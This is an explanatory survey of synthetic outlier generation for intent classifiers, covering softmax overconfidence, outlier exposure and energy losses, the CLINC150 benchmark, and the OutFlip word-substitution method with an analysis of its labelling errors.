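# Synthetic outliers made by word substitution for training text classifiers, and how bad examples are filtered

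## Teaching a text classifier to reject unfamiliar inputs, up to 2020

A text classifier assigns every input one label from a fixed list. The assistant in a banking app, for example, uses one to sort requests by intent, meaning the action the customer wants, such as transferring money, checking a balance or paying a bill. Some customers ask for things that are not on the list. An ordinary classifier has no label for "none of these", so it assigns the request to one of its known classes, and the assistant does something unrelated. Researchers call such a request an outlier, or an out-of-distribution, out-of-domain or out-of-scope input. Text that belongs to a known class is in-distribution.

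One way to teach a classifier to reject unfamiliar inputs is to train it on examples of outliers. Real outliers are hard to find, so researchers write programs that make synthetic ones. One of the easiest methods is word substitution, in which the program replaces a word or two in an ordinary training sentence and labels the result an outlier. In *Energy-based Unknown Intent Detection with Data Manipulation*, Ouyang, Ye and colleagues (2021) start with the question "How much did I spend this week", identify "spend" as the class word (the word that largely determines the class), and replace it with "drink" or "lose".

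A sentence altered by replacing words may still belong to a known class, or be so odd that the classifier learns nothing from it. Training on such sentences can make the classifier worse, so researchers became interested in filters, which discard doubtful examples, and in weighting, which keeps them but reduces their influence. Word substitution became a distinct method around 2021, but the training losses, the tests and the idea of what makes an outlier useful are older.

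### Why a classifier is confident about requests it does not support

Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, trace the problem to the closed-world assumption, the assumption that the inputs a system meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data. The last step of a standard classifier has this assumption built in. The network computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

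$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}}$$

Here $f_y(x)$ is the logit of class $y$ for the input $x$, and $K$ is the number of known classes.

Suppose the banking assistant knows three intents: transfer, balance and pay bill. A customer types "move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking", and the logits are 10, 5 and 4 (all logits here are invented for illustration). Another customer asks how long wire transfers take, which the assistant does not support. This request provides less evidence for every intent, so its logits are only 4, −1 and −2. Subtracting the largest logit from each leaves the softmax unchanged and gives 0, −5 and −6 for both requests. The exponentials are 1, 0.0067 and 0.0025, which sum to 1.0092, so "transfer" gets 1/1.0092, or 99.1%, both times. That figure depends only on how far the "transfer" logit is above the other two, so it can be just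 as high when none of the three intents fits.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attributed this overconfidence to the exponential in softmax, which grows so fast that small additions to a logit can change the probabilities greatly. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. But they also found that the top probability tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, even when both are high. A system can therefore reject any input whose top probability falls below a threshold. This method, called maximum softmax probability, needs no outliers, and nearly all later methods are compared against it.

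Rejecting low-scoring requests works least well when an unsupported request resembles a supported one. *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems* (Zheng, Chen and Huang, 2019) gives the example of a phone without a Bluetooth module whose owner says "Turn on the Bluetooth please". The pattern "turn on … please" is common in requests the phone does support, so this request can also score high.

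### Three ways of training on outliers

The simplest method adds a reject class, $K+1$, to a classifier's $K$ known classes and trains the classifier to recognize it from outliers, just as it learns the other classes from their examples. A variant first runs a separate two-way classifier that decides only whether the request is supported. Both are easy to build, but a single class has to cover everything people might say outside the known classes. Zheng and colleagues point out that a large number of irrelevant outliers also unbalances the training data.

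Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, left the list of labels alone and changed the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p(c \mid x')\Big]$$

The first term, as usual, rewards correct labels on known-class text. The second is smallest when every class gets the same probability, $1/K$, on the outliers $x'$. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two, and the three researchers set it to 1 for text. In the banking example, the wire-transfer question has log probabilities of about −0.01, −5.01 and −6.01, so the second term is 3.68, compared with 1.10 for an even split in thirds. Training on such questions pushes the prediction towards the even split, and a threshold on the top probability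 can then catch them. Training this way is called outlier exposure. Zheng and colleagues use a similar method that maximises the entropy (the spread) of the prediction on outliers, which also pushes it towards an even split. In the 2018 comparison, exposure to outliers also improved a classifier with a reject class, but that classifier still detected outliers less well than an ordinary one trained with the loss above.

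The third way works on the logits before the softmax throws away their common level. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input as

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

where $T$ is a temperature, here 1. High energy marks an outlier. The two banking requests, identical under the softmax, have energies of −10.01 and −4.01. Liu and colleagues show a real pair of pictures with the same pattern: softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, energies of −11.19 and −7.11. They also derive the connection between the scores. The log of the top softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit, and since familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher top logit, the two partly cancel.

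Any trained classifier yields an energy without retraining. Outliers come in when the gap is too small. The energy loss has two margins, $m_{\text{in}}$ and $m_{\text{out}}$:

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x'))^2\big]$$

With margins of −9 and −3, the transfer request at −10.01 adds nothing to the loss. The wire-transfer question at −4.01 is below −3, so it adds about 1.02, and training raises its energy. Liu and colleagues justify the score by its link to probability density. When the classifier is interpreted as an energy-based model, likely inputs have low energy. This argument needs some caution because the ordinary classification loss depends only on differences between logits. It does not by itself fix their common level, though training with margins does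 so directly. The finding that this level carries information is mostly empirical.

### How researchers measure rejection

Two of the usual measures depend only on the unfamiliarity score. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a random outlier scores higher than a random known-class input. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5, but lower values are possible. *NoiER* (Jang and Lukasiewicz, 2021) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to sort news headlines by topic, and used tweets about Covid-19 as outliers. The AUROC was 0.76, below the 0.83 of a simple classifier based on word counts. When BERT was trained on the tweets and headlines were the outliers, its AUROC fell to 0.41, which means it was more often than not more confident about a headline than about a tweet of the kind it knew.

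AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system uses only one. FPR95 sets the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of known-class inputs, then measures the share of outliers it wrongly accepts, so lower is better. On an image benchmark, Liu and colleagues cut FPR95 from 51% to 33% by replacing the softmax score with an energy score. Fine-tuning on outliers reduced it to 8.5% with the outlier exposure loss and 3.3% with the energy loss. Hendrycks and colleagues treat outliers as the positive class, so their FPR90 is the share of known-class inputs that the detector wrongly flags as outliers when it catches 90% of the actual outliers, and it is not interchangeable with Liu and colleagues' FPR95.

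Macro F1 is computed from final labels instead of scores. For each class, precision ($P$) is the share of inputs given that label that belong to the class, and recall ($R$) is the share of inputs in the class that get the label. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, and macro F1 averages it over all classes, giving each equal weight regardless of its number of inputs. All outliers together count as one class, so with 112 known intents they carry less than 1% of the weight, and a system can score well while missing most of them. *DROID* (2025), a detection method, therefore reports separate figures for the known classes and the unknown one, as well as the combined average.

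### CLINC150 and the known-class test

Most of the experiments with word substitution use CLINC150, a dataset that Larson, Mahendran and colleagues built at the company Clinc and described in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019). It has 22,500 short requests for 150 intents, with 100 requests per intent for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. The intents fall into ten domains, including banking, travel and kitchen. Each domain has fifteen intents, which also allows tests within a single domain (*Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference*, 2020). Another 1,200 requests, such as "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom", fit none of the 150 intents.

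Crowd workers wrote all of the data. Some outliers were requests that workers wrote for a listed intent but that matched none. For the rest, Larson and colleagues gave workers prompts on topics outside the list, but only about 69% of the resulting requests were out of scope. The others fell within a known class, or close enough to one to need an expert's judgment, and checking took people who knew all 150 intents. Programs that generate outliers can make the same mistake, since even people trying to write them often did.

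Most other datasets have no outliers of their own, so researchers treat some of the classes as unknown. Lin and Xu (2019), in *Deep Unknown Intent Detection with Margin Loss*, took the procedure from earlier work of 2016 and 2017. They pick 25%, 50% or 75% of the classes at random as known, with larger classes more likely to be picked. They delete the remaining classes from the training and validation data but keep them in the test data, where the correct answer for them is "unknown". Because the result depends on which classes are picked, they average ten runs. *A Post-processing Method for Detecting Unknown Intent of Dialogue System* (2020) follows the same steps. On CLINC150, picking 25% of the classes leaves about 38 known intents and about 112 that serve as outliers. The dataset's own outliers can also be added to the test data. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual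 Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) moves all 1,200 of them there because its method trains on no labelled outliers.

The choice of classes matters as much as their number. Lin and Xu compared SNIPS, a dataset of seven voice-assistant intents from different domains, with ATIS, whose 18 intents all concern air travel. With 75% of classes known, their detector reached a macro F1 of 78.8 for unknown intents on SNIPS but only 39.6 on ATIS, where unknown intents are often similar to known ones. The softmax baseline with a threshold of 0.5 scored only 0.0, 6.2 and 8.3 on SNIPS as the share of known classes rose. This is partly because the classifier has only about two classes when a quarter of the seven are known. The larger of two probabilities that add up to one is never below 0.5, so the rule could not reject anything in that case.

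Larson and colleagues also objected that holding out whole classes produces outliers that form a few coherent groups, whereas real users' out-of-scope inputs are more varied. *DROID* still holds out whole classes, using the three shares of known classes, on CLINC150, Banking77 (77 intents in 13,083 banking questions) and StackOverflow (20,000 programming questions in 20 classes). *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection* (2026) evaluates on the same three datasets.

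### Where the outliers came from before word substitution

The first source of training outliers was text unrelated to the task. Hendrycks and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on three tasks (classifying newsgroup posts, questions and film reviews), then fine-tuned each with the outlier exposure loss on sentences from Wikipedia. AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.98 on the newsgroup posts, from 0.82 to 0.99 on the questions and from 0.62 to 0.89 on the reviews. The training and test outliers came from different datasets, so what the classifiers had learned carried over to outliers from new sources.

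Their side experiments, most of them on images, bear more directly on synthetic outliers, which did not look promising in 2018. Using ordinary pictures with added noise as outliers failed because the network memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and did not learn to detect new kinds of outlier. Drawing the outliers from more classes of pictures helped up to a point. The area under the precision-recall curve, a summary score for detection, was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with thirty and 85.3% with fifty. In the text experiments, detection improved significantly when the researchers preprocessed the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the task's own data, because the raw sentences were too easy to tell apart from it. They also tried outliers from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make examples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real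 ones. On one image task the false alarm rate was 32.3% without outliers, 37.3% with the GAN's outliers, and 11.8% after further training on real pictures.

Unrelated text is less useful for training an assistant whose users make sensible requests that it doesn't support. Larson and colleagues tried outliers of that kind, written by people. After training on 100 of them, BERT with a reject class labelled 96.9% of the supported requests correctly but caught only 40.3% of the outliers. With 250 it caught 59.2%, and the best system tested reached 66.0%. More handwritten outliers helped, but they were expensive. The team then added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the 250 outliers in a two-stage system, and compared that with a version that balanced the data by using fewer supported requests. With the Wikipedia sentences, three classifiers caught more outliers, rising from 25.6% to 39.7% in the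 best case. The two strongest caught fewer, with BERT falling from 46.5% to 40.4% and a network over sentence embeddings from 52.8% to 32.4%. These mixed results give little reason to add Wikipedia sentences, and they don't isolate the sentences' effect, because the two versions also used different numbers of supported requests.

In *Enhancing Out-Of-Domain Utterance Detection with Data Augmentation Based on Word Embeddings*, Feng and Lin (2019) studied which outliers to keep when a system can hold only a few hundred. They expected sets with more widely spread words to work better. Word embeddings represent words as vectors, with similar words close together. Feng and Lin measured the spread of a set by the average cosine similarity between all pairs of different words in it, with a lower average meaning wider coverage. They drew many random sets from a pool of 10,000 machine-made sentences,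 trained a classifier with a reject class on each, and counted falsely accepted outliers. The more dispersed sets did better on all four tasks. On StackOverflow questions, their false acceptance rate was 14.4%, compared with 17.0% for the less dispersed sets. On the other tasks, the gain was between about half a point and two points. This is an early filter for synthetic outliers, but it scores whole sets rather than individual sentences, and the test outliers were random sentences too. Feng and Lin note that they did not relate the outliers to the known classes and leave that for later work.

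Ryu, Koo and colleagues (2018), in *Out-of-domain Detection based on Generative Adversarial Network*, trained a GAN whose generator imitated known-class sentences as vectors of 300 numbers rather than as text, and used its discriminator as the detector. On Korean requests to a dialogue system, the equal error rate, the point where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent, was 8.96%. This was slightly better than the 9.24% of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild familiar inputs and rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. The first version of the generator had an error rate of 15.93% and suffered from mode collapse, producing nearly the same output repeatedly. When Zheng and colleagues ran the method on CLINC150, it was barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.52. In a different setting, Lee and Shalyminov (2019), in *Contextual Out-of-Domain Utterance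 Handling With Counterfeit Data Augmentation*, avoided collecting outliers by inserting counterfeit turns into dialogues.

Zheng and colleagues wanted to generate actual sentences. Their system has an autoencoder that turns a sentence into a code and back, a generator that turns random noise into fake codes, and a discriminator that tries to tell fake codes from real ones. These three parts should make the output resemble known-class text. The system also has an auxiliary classifier that reads the decoded sentence, and the generator learns to make this classifier's prediction as even as possible across the intents. Together, these two training objectives are meant to yield sentences that look like supported requests but belong to no intent. The intent classifier then trains on these sentences with the entropy version of outlier exposure.

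One baseline was the crudest form of word substitution, which randomly replaces each word of a training sentence with probability one half. The tests used CLINC150 and Chinese requests to Bixby, Samsung's assistant. The Bixby classifier was tested on near and far outliers. The near outliers came from 310 intents that the team had held out, so most of them closely resembled supported requests. The far outliers were chit-chat and nonsense. The table gives FPR95 in per cent.

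| Outliers used in training | CLINC150 | Bixby, near outliers | Bixby, far outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, softmax threshold only | 39.7 | 77.8 | 52.3 |
| Sentences with randomly replaced words | 34.0 | 77.9 | 19.2 |
| Sentences from the generator | 25.0 | 76.2 | 7.7 |
| Unlabelled mixture of supported and unsupported requests | 33.2 | 96.4 | 38.4 |

Random replacement helped greatly against far outliers but not against near ones. That is plausible, since half-scrambled sentences resemble nonsense more than a sensible request for something else. It also lowered accuracy on the known intents of CLINC150 from 92.6% to 91.0%, whereas the generator's sentences raised it to 93.3%. The generator was better in every comparison, but its advantage against near outliers was small, and on CLINC150 a method that uses no outliers, only an adjusted softmax score, reached 26.0%.

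The experiment in the last row unintentionally tested the effect of wrong labels, because the mixture contained many supported requests and the loss trained the classifier to be unsure about them. AUROC on the near outliers fell to 0.34, far below chance. Detection on CLINC150 showed no similar drop, even though 10,000 of the 10,250 sentences in that mixture belonged to known classes, so the share of wrong labels cannot fully explain the damage. Accuracy on the known CLINC150 intents fell to 89.8%. When the team used the mixture to train the generator but left it out of the classifier's loss, FPR95 on the near outliers improved to 71.7%.

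The generated sentences are odd. Examples in the paper include "Can you help me an setting" and "I'd like to include the email my my dinner". In *OodGAN*, Marek and Auvray (2021) dropped the autoencoder, which made the system hard to train, and generated words directly. They report an FPR95 28% lower, in relative terms, than the previous best on CLINC150. Adversarial generators still have drawbacks even when their sentences improve. Jang and Lukasiewicz observe that the classifier comes to depend on the quality of the generator, and that both must be retrained when the training data changes.

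### Close to the known classes, but outside them

By 2020 these attempts had produced a fairly definite idea of a good training outlier. Zheng and colleagues observe that most outliers that reach a real assistant share phrases and patterns with supported requests but match no intent. A classifier accepts these by mistake, and a training example far from the known classes helps little in learning where the boundary around them runs. Jang and Lukasiewicz set two conditions, that the sentence should be similar in form to known-class sentences and that it must still be an outlier. Changing one word of a real request easily meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because the closer a sentence stays to its source, the more likely it is to keep the meaning.

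When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, their classifiers got better at detecting the hardest cases but slightly worse at detecting plain noise. The classifiers also learned from outliers that were nothing like those in the test. A classifier trained only on near outliers may therefore miss some that are further away. The case for near outliers is strongest for assistants, whose users mostly make reasonable requests.

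Automatically generated outliers can be poor training examples in four ways. A sentence may still belong to a known class, so its outlier label is wrong. It may be so unlike real requests that the classifier would have rejected it anyway. It may carry traces of the editing, such as broken grammar or a word that only the program uses, and the classifier then learns to spot those traces. Or the examples may be too similar to one another, so the classifier learns to reject only one kind of outlier.

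Ouyang and colleagues describe some generated sentences as "useless or even harmful for tuning the classifier", because fitting them weakens its ability to generalise. Throughout this literature, "harmful" means harmful to training, so even a polite question about a bank balance is harmful if it is labelled "outlier".

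## Swapping the most important word with the help of the classifier's gradient, 2021

*OutFlip* (Choi, Shin and colleagues, 2021) creates near outliers by finding sentences that a classifier gets wrong. The program, also named OutFlip, takes a sentence from a known class and replaces a word that largely determines the class. It adds the new sentence to the training data as an outlier only if the classifier still predicts the old class. The program needs only the known-class sentences and a classifier trained on them, with no collected outliers or separately trained generator. Lang and colleagues call such methods phrase distortion, because they change selected phrases of real sentences instead of borrowing text from elsewhere or generating it from noise.

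### Reversing the HotFlip attack

OutFlip adapts *HotFlip*, an attack that Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) designed to fool text classifiers. HotFlip makes a small change that keeps the meaning of a text but changes the classifier's prediction. In one news sentence about Soweto's birthday, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the prediction from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. Such edits had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy was 87.49% on clean sentences and 85.71% on altered ones.

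Swapping whole words is harder for an attacker, because a new word often changes the meaning. If "good" becomes "bad" in a film review, the classifier should change its answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a swap only if the two words were the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also ruled out stop words (very common words such as "the") and other forms of the same word. Under these limits they found only 41 successful examples, 2% of the film reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly.

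OutFlip looks for the opposite kind of sentence, one whose meaning has changed although the prediction has not. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, give the two kinds formal definitions. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's prediction for a sentence $x$, $\mathcal{O}(x)$ its true label, and $\tilde{x}$ the altered sentence. For a sentence that the classifier labels correctly, the two definitions are

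$$\text{fickle:}\quad f(\tilde{x}) \neq f(x),\quad \mathcal{O}(\tilde{x}) = \mathcal{O}(x)$$

$$\text{obstinate:}\quad f(\tilde{x}) = f(x),\quad \mathcal{O}(\tilde{x}) \neq \mathcal{O}(x)$$

HotFlip searches for fickle examples, while OutFlip searches for obstinate ones. An obstinate example only needs a true label that differs from the original sentence's, but the true label of an OutFlip sentence must differ from every known class.

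Obstinate examples are easy to find. Chen and colleagues replaced "difference" with "sameness" in one of a pair of questions about analog and digital systems, and BERT's confidence that the questions were duplicates rose from 92.2% to 97.6%. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, replacing one word with its antonym fooled an ordinary BERT in 57% of attempts.

Training a classifier against one kind of attack can make it more vulnerable to the other. When Chen and colleagues trained BERT to withstand synonym swaps, the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 37% to 11%, but the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 57% to 63%. Training on both kinds lowered the rates to about 26% and 34%. OutFlip adds only sentences whose meaning is supposed to have changed, so it may have the opposite effect and make the classifier reject harmless rewordings of supported requests.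 This is one reason to measure accuracy on the known classes as well as outlier detection.

### Choosing the word to replace

Replacing an unimportant word produces false outliers. "How much did I spend this week" is still a question about spending if "week" becomes "month". OutFlip therefore first estimates how much each word matters to the prediction. It uses the score from TextFooler, an attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues built in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) for cases where the attacker can see a model's outputs but not its gradients.

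TextFooler deletes a word $w$ and measures the fall in the probability of the correct class $y$. If the prediction switches to another class $\bar{y}$, it adds the rise in that class's probability:

$$I_w = \big[p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{\setminus w})\big] + \big[p(\bar{y} \mid x_{\setminus w}) - p(\bar{y} \mid x)\big]$$

Here $x_{\setminus w}$ is the sentence without the word, and the second bracket is absent when the prediction stays the same. OutFlip replaces the word with a mask instead of deleting it. One advantage is that the other words keep their positions. A convolutional classifier processes short runs of adjacent words, and deleting a word would make its two neighbors adjacent.

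Suppose a classifier gives the spending question a probability of 0.95 for "spending history" and 0.03 for "balance" (these numbers, and the probabilities and vectors below, are invented). With "spend" masked, the probabilities become 0.30 and 0.60, so the importance of "spend" is the drop of 0.65 plus the rise of 0.57, or 1.22. With "week" masked, the probability of "spending history" falls only to 0.93, so the importance of "week" is 0.02.

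A score from one sentence can be misleading, so OutFlip lists five core words for each class and targets those for replacement. This approach depends on a few words providing most of the evidence for a class. Jin and colleagues' attack supports this, at least for the classifiers of that period. They cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing an average of 16.7% of the words.

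Changing one core word also leaves nearly all of the original wording in place, so it avoids the half-scrambled sentences that Zheng and colleagues' random replacement produces.

### Choosing the new word

Most words in the vocabulary would make a poor replacement. Many would change the classifier's prediction, which suggests that the classifier has little to learn from the new sentence. Finding exactly which words leave the prediction unchanged would mean running the classifier on every swap, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains. SNIPS has 13,084 training sentences and 11,971 different words, so trying every word in one position per sentence would take about 157 million runs.

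HotFlip avoids most of this work by using the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as the input changes. If $e_w$ is the embedding of the old word and $e_{w'}$ that of the new one, the estimated change in the loss $J$ is

$$\Delta J \approx (e_{w'} - e_w)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_w} J(x, y)$$

One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient. After that, each candidate requires only a subtraction and a dot product. The estimate is first-order, meaning it treats the loss as linear near the old word.

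In a two-dimensional example, the embedding of "spend" is (0.6, 0.4) and the gradient of the loss is (0.04, −0.02). For "drink", at (0.1, 0.9), the difference from "spend" is (−0.5, 0.5). The estimated change in the loss is −0.02 − 0.01 = −0.03, so the classifier's confidence in "spending history" should rise slightly. For "transfer", at (0.9, −0.6), the difference is (0.3, −1.0) and the estimated change is 0.012 + 0.02 = +0.032. HotFlip would select "transfer" because it looks for the largest increase in the loss, while OutFlip would select "drink" because it aims to preserve the original prediction.

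OutFlip keeps the top 1% of the vocabulary by this estimate, which would be about 120 words for a vocabulary the size of SNIPS's. The estimate is rough because the network is not linear and two words can be far apart in the embedding space, so it makes sense to keep a shortlist. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) measured the error in a different setting, an attack on search systems. The swap ranked highest by the gradient was the best one only 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time.

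The shortlist of words that best preserve the prediction includes synonyms, and replacing "spend" with "pay" gives another question about spending. To make sure the meaning changes, OutFlip therefore limits the similarity between the old word and the new one to at most 0.3, whereas HotFlip requires at least 0.8 to preserve the meaning.

The similarity ceiling is a crude test of meaning. It compares two words without their sentence, so it can allow a replacement that has a different meaning but leaves the user requesting the same service. It can also exclude good replacements, such as opposites. Opposites often occur in the same contexts, so their embeddings can be quite similar, even though swapping one for the other may turn a supported request into an unsupported one.

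### The classifier as its own judge

In the last step, OutFlip runs the classifier on the finished sentence and keeps the sentence only if the classifier still predicts the old class. This check uses the classifier's actual prediction instead of the rough estimate. It discards sentences that no longer resemble the old class, judging by that prediction, including many that are too odd to be useful for training.

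But the check measures whether the classifier accepts the sentence, and the classifier may be wrong to accept it. The table gives the outcome for each kind of altered sentence.

| True status of the altered sentence | Classifier predicts the old class | Classifier predicts another class |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | Kept, and useful for training | Discarded |
| Still in the old class | Kept as a false outlier | Discarded |
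| In another known class | Kept as a false outlier | Discarded |

All three kinds pass when the prediction stays the same, so the check cannot distinguish a useful outlier from a false one. A sentence that still belongs to the old class is especially likely to pass because the classifier's prediction is still correct, so earlier steps have to filter such sentences out. The check also discards outliers that the classifier confidently puts in a different known class, which would have been useful because a deployed assistant would act on those mistakes too.

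### Results on three datasets

Choi and colleagues tested the method on SNIPS, ATIS and a Korean corpus. They hid some classes during training, as Lin and Xu had done, and averaged the results over ten random choices of known classes. On SNIPS with 25% of the classes known, adding OutFlip's sentences to the training data raised the macro F1 of a plain convolutional classifier from 34.24 to 78.02.

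Part of this large gain comes from a very low starting point. As the zero score in Lin and Xu's comparison showed, a softmax threshold of 0.5 rejects nothing when only two classes are known. The test data has 700 requests, about 100 per class, so a classifier that recognised both known classes perfectly but rejected nothing would put about 500 outliers into those two classes. Its F1 for outliers would be zero, and its macro F1 over the three classes would be between about 30 and 43, depending on how the outliers were divided. The measured starting score of 34.24 is within that range. The result shows that OutFlip can teach a classifier with no working reject option to reject many outliers, but not that it has a 44-point advantage over a well-chosen threshold.

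Detectors trained without outliers already did well in this setting. Lin and Xu's detector reached an F1 of 79.2 on the unknown class, and the detector in *A Post-processing Method for Detecting Unknown Intent of Dialogue System* reached 79.8. Both scores exclude the known classes, so they cannot be compared with OutFlip's 78.02.

On the Korean corpus, OutFlip lowered scores by 2 to 5 points when 75% of the classes were known. Choi and colleagues blamed the word embeddings, which scored 51.33% for Korean and 83.17% for English in their comparison. This explanation is plausible because OutFlip uses the embeddings in both the estimate and the similarity ceiling. If two synonyms have distant embeddings, one can replace the other despite the ceiling, and the program then labels a supported request as an outlier. Other researchers chose replacement words with language models the same year. These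 models depend less on fixed vectors because they also use the rest of the sentence.

The corpus itself may have contributed. In *Integrated Eojeol Embedding for Erroneous Sentence Classification in Korean Chatbots* (2020), Choi, Park and colleagues, an overlapping team, describe it as 127,322 sentences with 48 intents, such as asking about the weather or playing a podcast. One intent, named OOD, holds meaningless sentences, and another holds short answers such as "yes". When the OOD intent is among the known classes, which is most likely when most classes are known, the classifier has to separate meaningless sentences from synthetic outliers, some of which may also make little sense. Replacing the word in a one-word answer would leave no other word to tie the altered sentence to its old class.

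Macro F1 also makes a gain harder to achieve. With 36 of the 48 intents known, the outlier class directly accounts for only 1/37 of the score, compared with a third in the SNIPS test. False outliers lower the recall of the known classes, so when those classes dominate the score, the harm from even a small share of false outliers can outweigh the benefit of better outlier detection.

Choi and colleagues also trained BERT on outliers that OutFlip had produced with the convolutional model, and BERT's detection improved too. This was not guaranteed, because the final check had confirmed only that the convolutional model accepted each sentence. The improvement suggests that many of the sentences exposed a weakness common to both networks. It also means that a developer can run the search on a small, fast model and use the results to train a larger one.

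### Fourteen errors in 200 examples

For the error analysis, Choi and colleagues sampled 200 of the synthetic outliers and judged 186, or 93%, to be correctly labelled (95% confidence interval about 89% to 96%). The crowd workers who wrote outliers for CLINC150 got only about 69% right. The tasks differ too much to compare the two figures directly, but a program that changes one well-chosen word can evidently produce fairly clean labels. However, a correctly labelled outlier may still be too easy or too similar to the others to help.

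In 12 of the 14 errors, OutFlip chose the wrong core word, replacing one that mattered to the classifier but did not determine the class. Masking can cause this error because it measures how much the classifier relies on a word, and that reliance may be an accident of the training data. If most requests for one intent mention Boston, masking "Boston" will lower the probability of that intent, and OutFlip may treat the city as a core word even though a request about Denver would still belong to the class. The similarity ceiling does not prevent this, since any sufficiently different word passes it. Neither does the final check, because the classifier correctly keeps its prediction.

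One error involved a sentence with two labels. A traveller may ask for flights and fares in the same request, and replacing the word behind one label can leave the other part intact, so the new sentence still needs an answer from the assistant. Wrong labels in ATIS also cause errors in any filter that starts from them. *A survey of joint intent detection and slot-filling models* (2021) cites an earlier finding that 2.5% of the intent labels in ATIS were wrong.

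The last error came from replacing "fare" with "airplane", which put the sentence into another known class. The program had found a real core word, and the new word did change the meaning. In an invented example, "What is the fare for this flight" belongs to a class about prices, while "what is the airplane for this flight" is a slightly awkward question about the type of aircraft, and ATIS has a class for those as well.

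The check missed this case because the classifier still predicted the old class. OutFlip is designed to find sentences for which that prediction has become wrong, but here the correct answer was a different known class, not "none of these". The program tests whether the prediction stays the same after the change, and has no independent evidence about where the changed sentence belongs. Labelling the sentence as an outlier trains the classifier to reject a request that the assistant supports.

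Other methods of generating outliers can have the same problem as OutFlip. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating Soft Labels for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection* that "hard" synthetic outliers can coincide with known intents, so labeling them all as definite outliers adds noise to training.

A second check could catch some of these errors if its mistakes differ from the classifier's. Two methods use one for a related task, checking synthetic sentences meant to belong to a known intent. *How DDAIR you?* (2026) turns each sentence into a vector with a separate sentence encoder, averages the example vectors for each intent, and flags a new sentence as ambiguous if the nearest average belongs to an intent other than the intended one. In *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), a second language model labels each synthetic user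 turn, and the turn enters the training data only if this label matches the first.

Neither rule works for outliers without changes. Every sentence has a nearest intent, even if it belongs to none of them, so an outlier filter based on distance would also need a threshold for "too close". A strict threshold would remove the airplane question, but also many near outliers. A language model that chooses among the known intents would need "none" as an option.

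### Why further rounds can add errors

A developer can repeat the search by retraining the classifier with the first batch of outliers and running OutFlip on the new version, which should reject many of the earlier sentences. The second search finds sentences that the new version still accepts. Choi and colleagues found that further rounds added errors when the classes were small and unbalanced.

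One cause is selection. Take 1,000 candidate sentences, of which 93% are true outliers, as in the error analysis. Suppose the retrained classifier still accepts 20% of the true outliers but 80% of the false ones, because it is still trained on real sentences like them. The next check then passes 186 true outliers and 56 false ones, and the share of wrong labels rises from 7% to 23%. These acceptance rates are invented, but whenever retraining removes a larger share of the true outliers than of the false ones, the classifier's acceptance becomes weaker evidence that a sentence is an outlier, even though the classifier has improved.

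The many small classes in ATIS add to the problem. According to *A Post-processing Method for Detecting Unknown Intent of Dialogue System*, the largest quarter of its 18 classes holds about 93.7% of the 4,978 training sentences. The remaining 13 or 14 classes have about 314 between them, or little more than 20 each on average. With so few sentences, an airline or a city can easily look like a core word. Each false outlier also has more influence, since there are only a handful of correctly labelled requests to offset it. If the retrained classifier begins to reject real requests in a small class, the next round computes its importance scores and runs its final check with a model that already represents that class badly.

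*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) describes a related failure, in which a network overfits to incorrect labels it predicted itself. OutFlip differs slightly because it labels every candidate "outlier". But the classifier's predictions determine which candidates enter the training data, so its errors can still carry over from one round to the next.

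## Swapping words with language models and weighting the results, 2021

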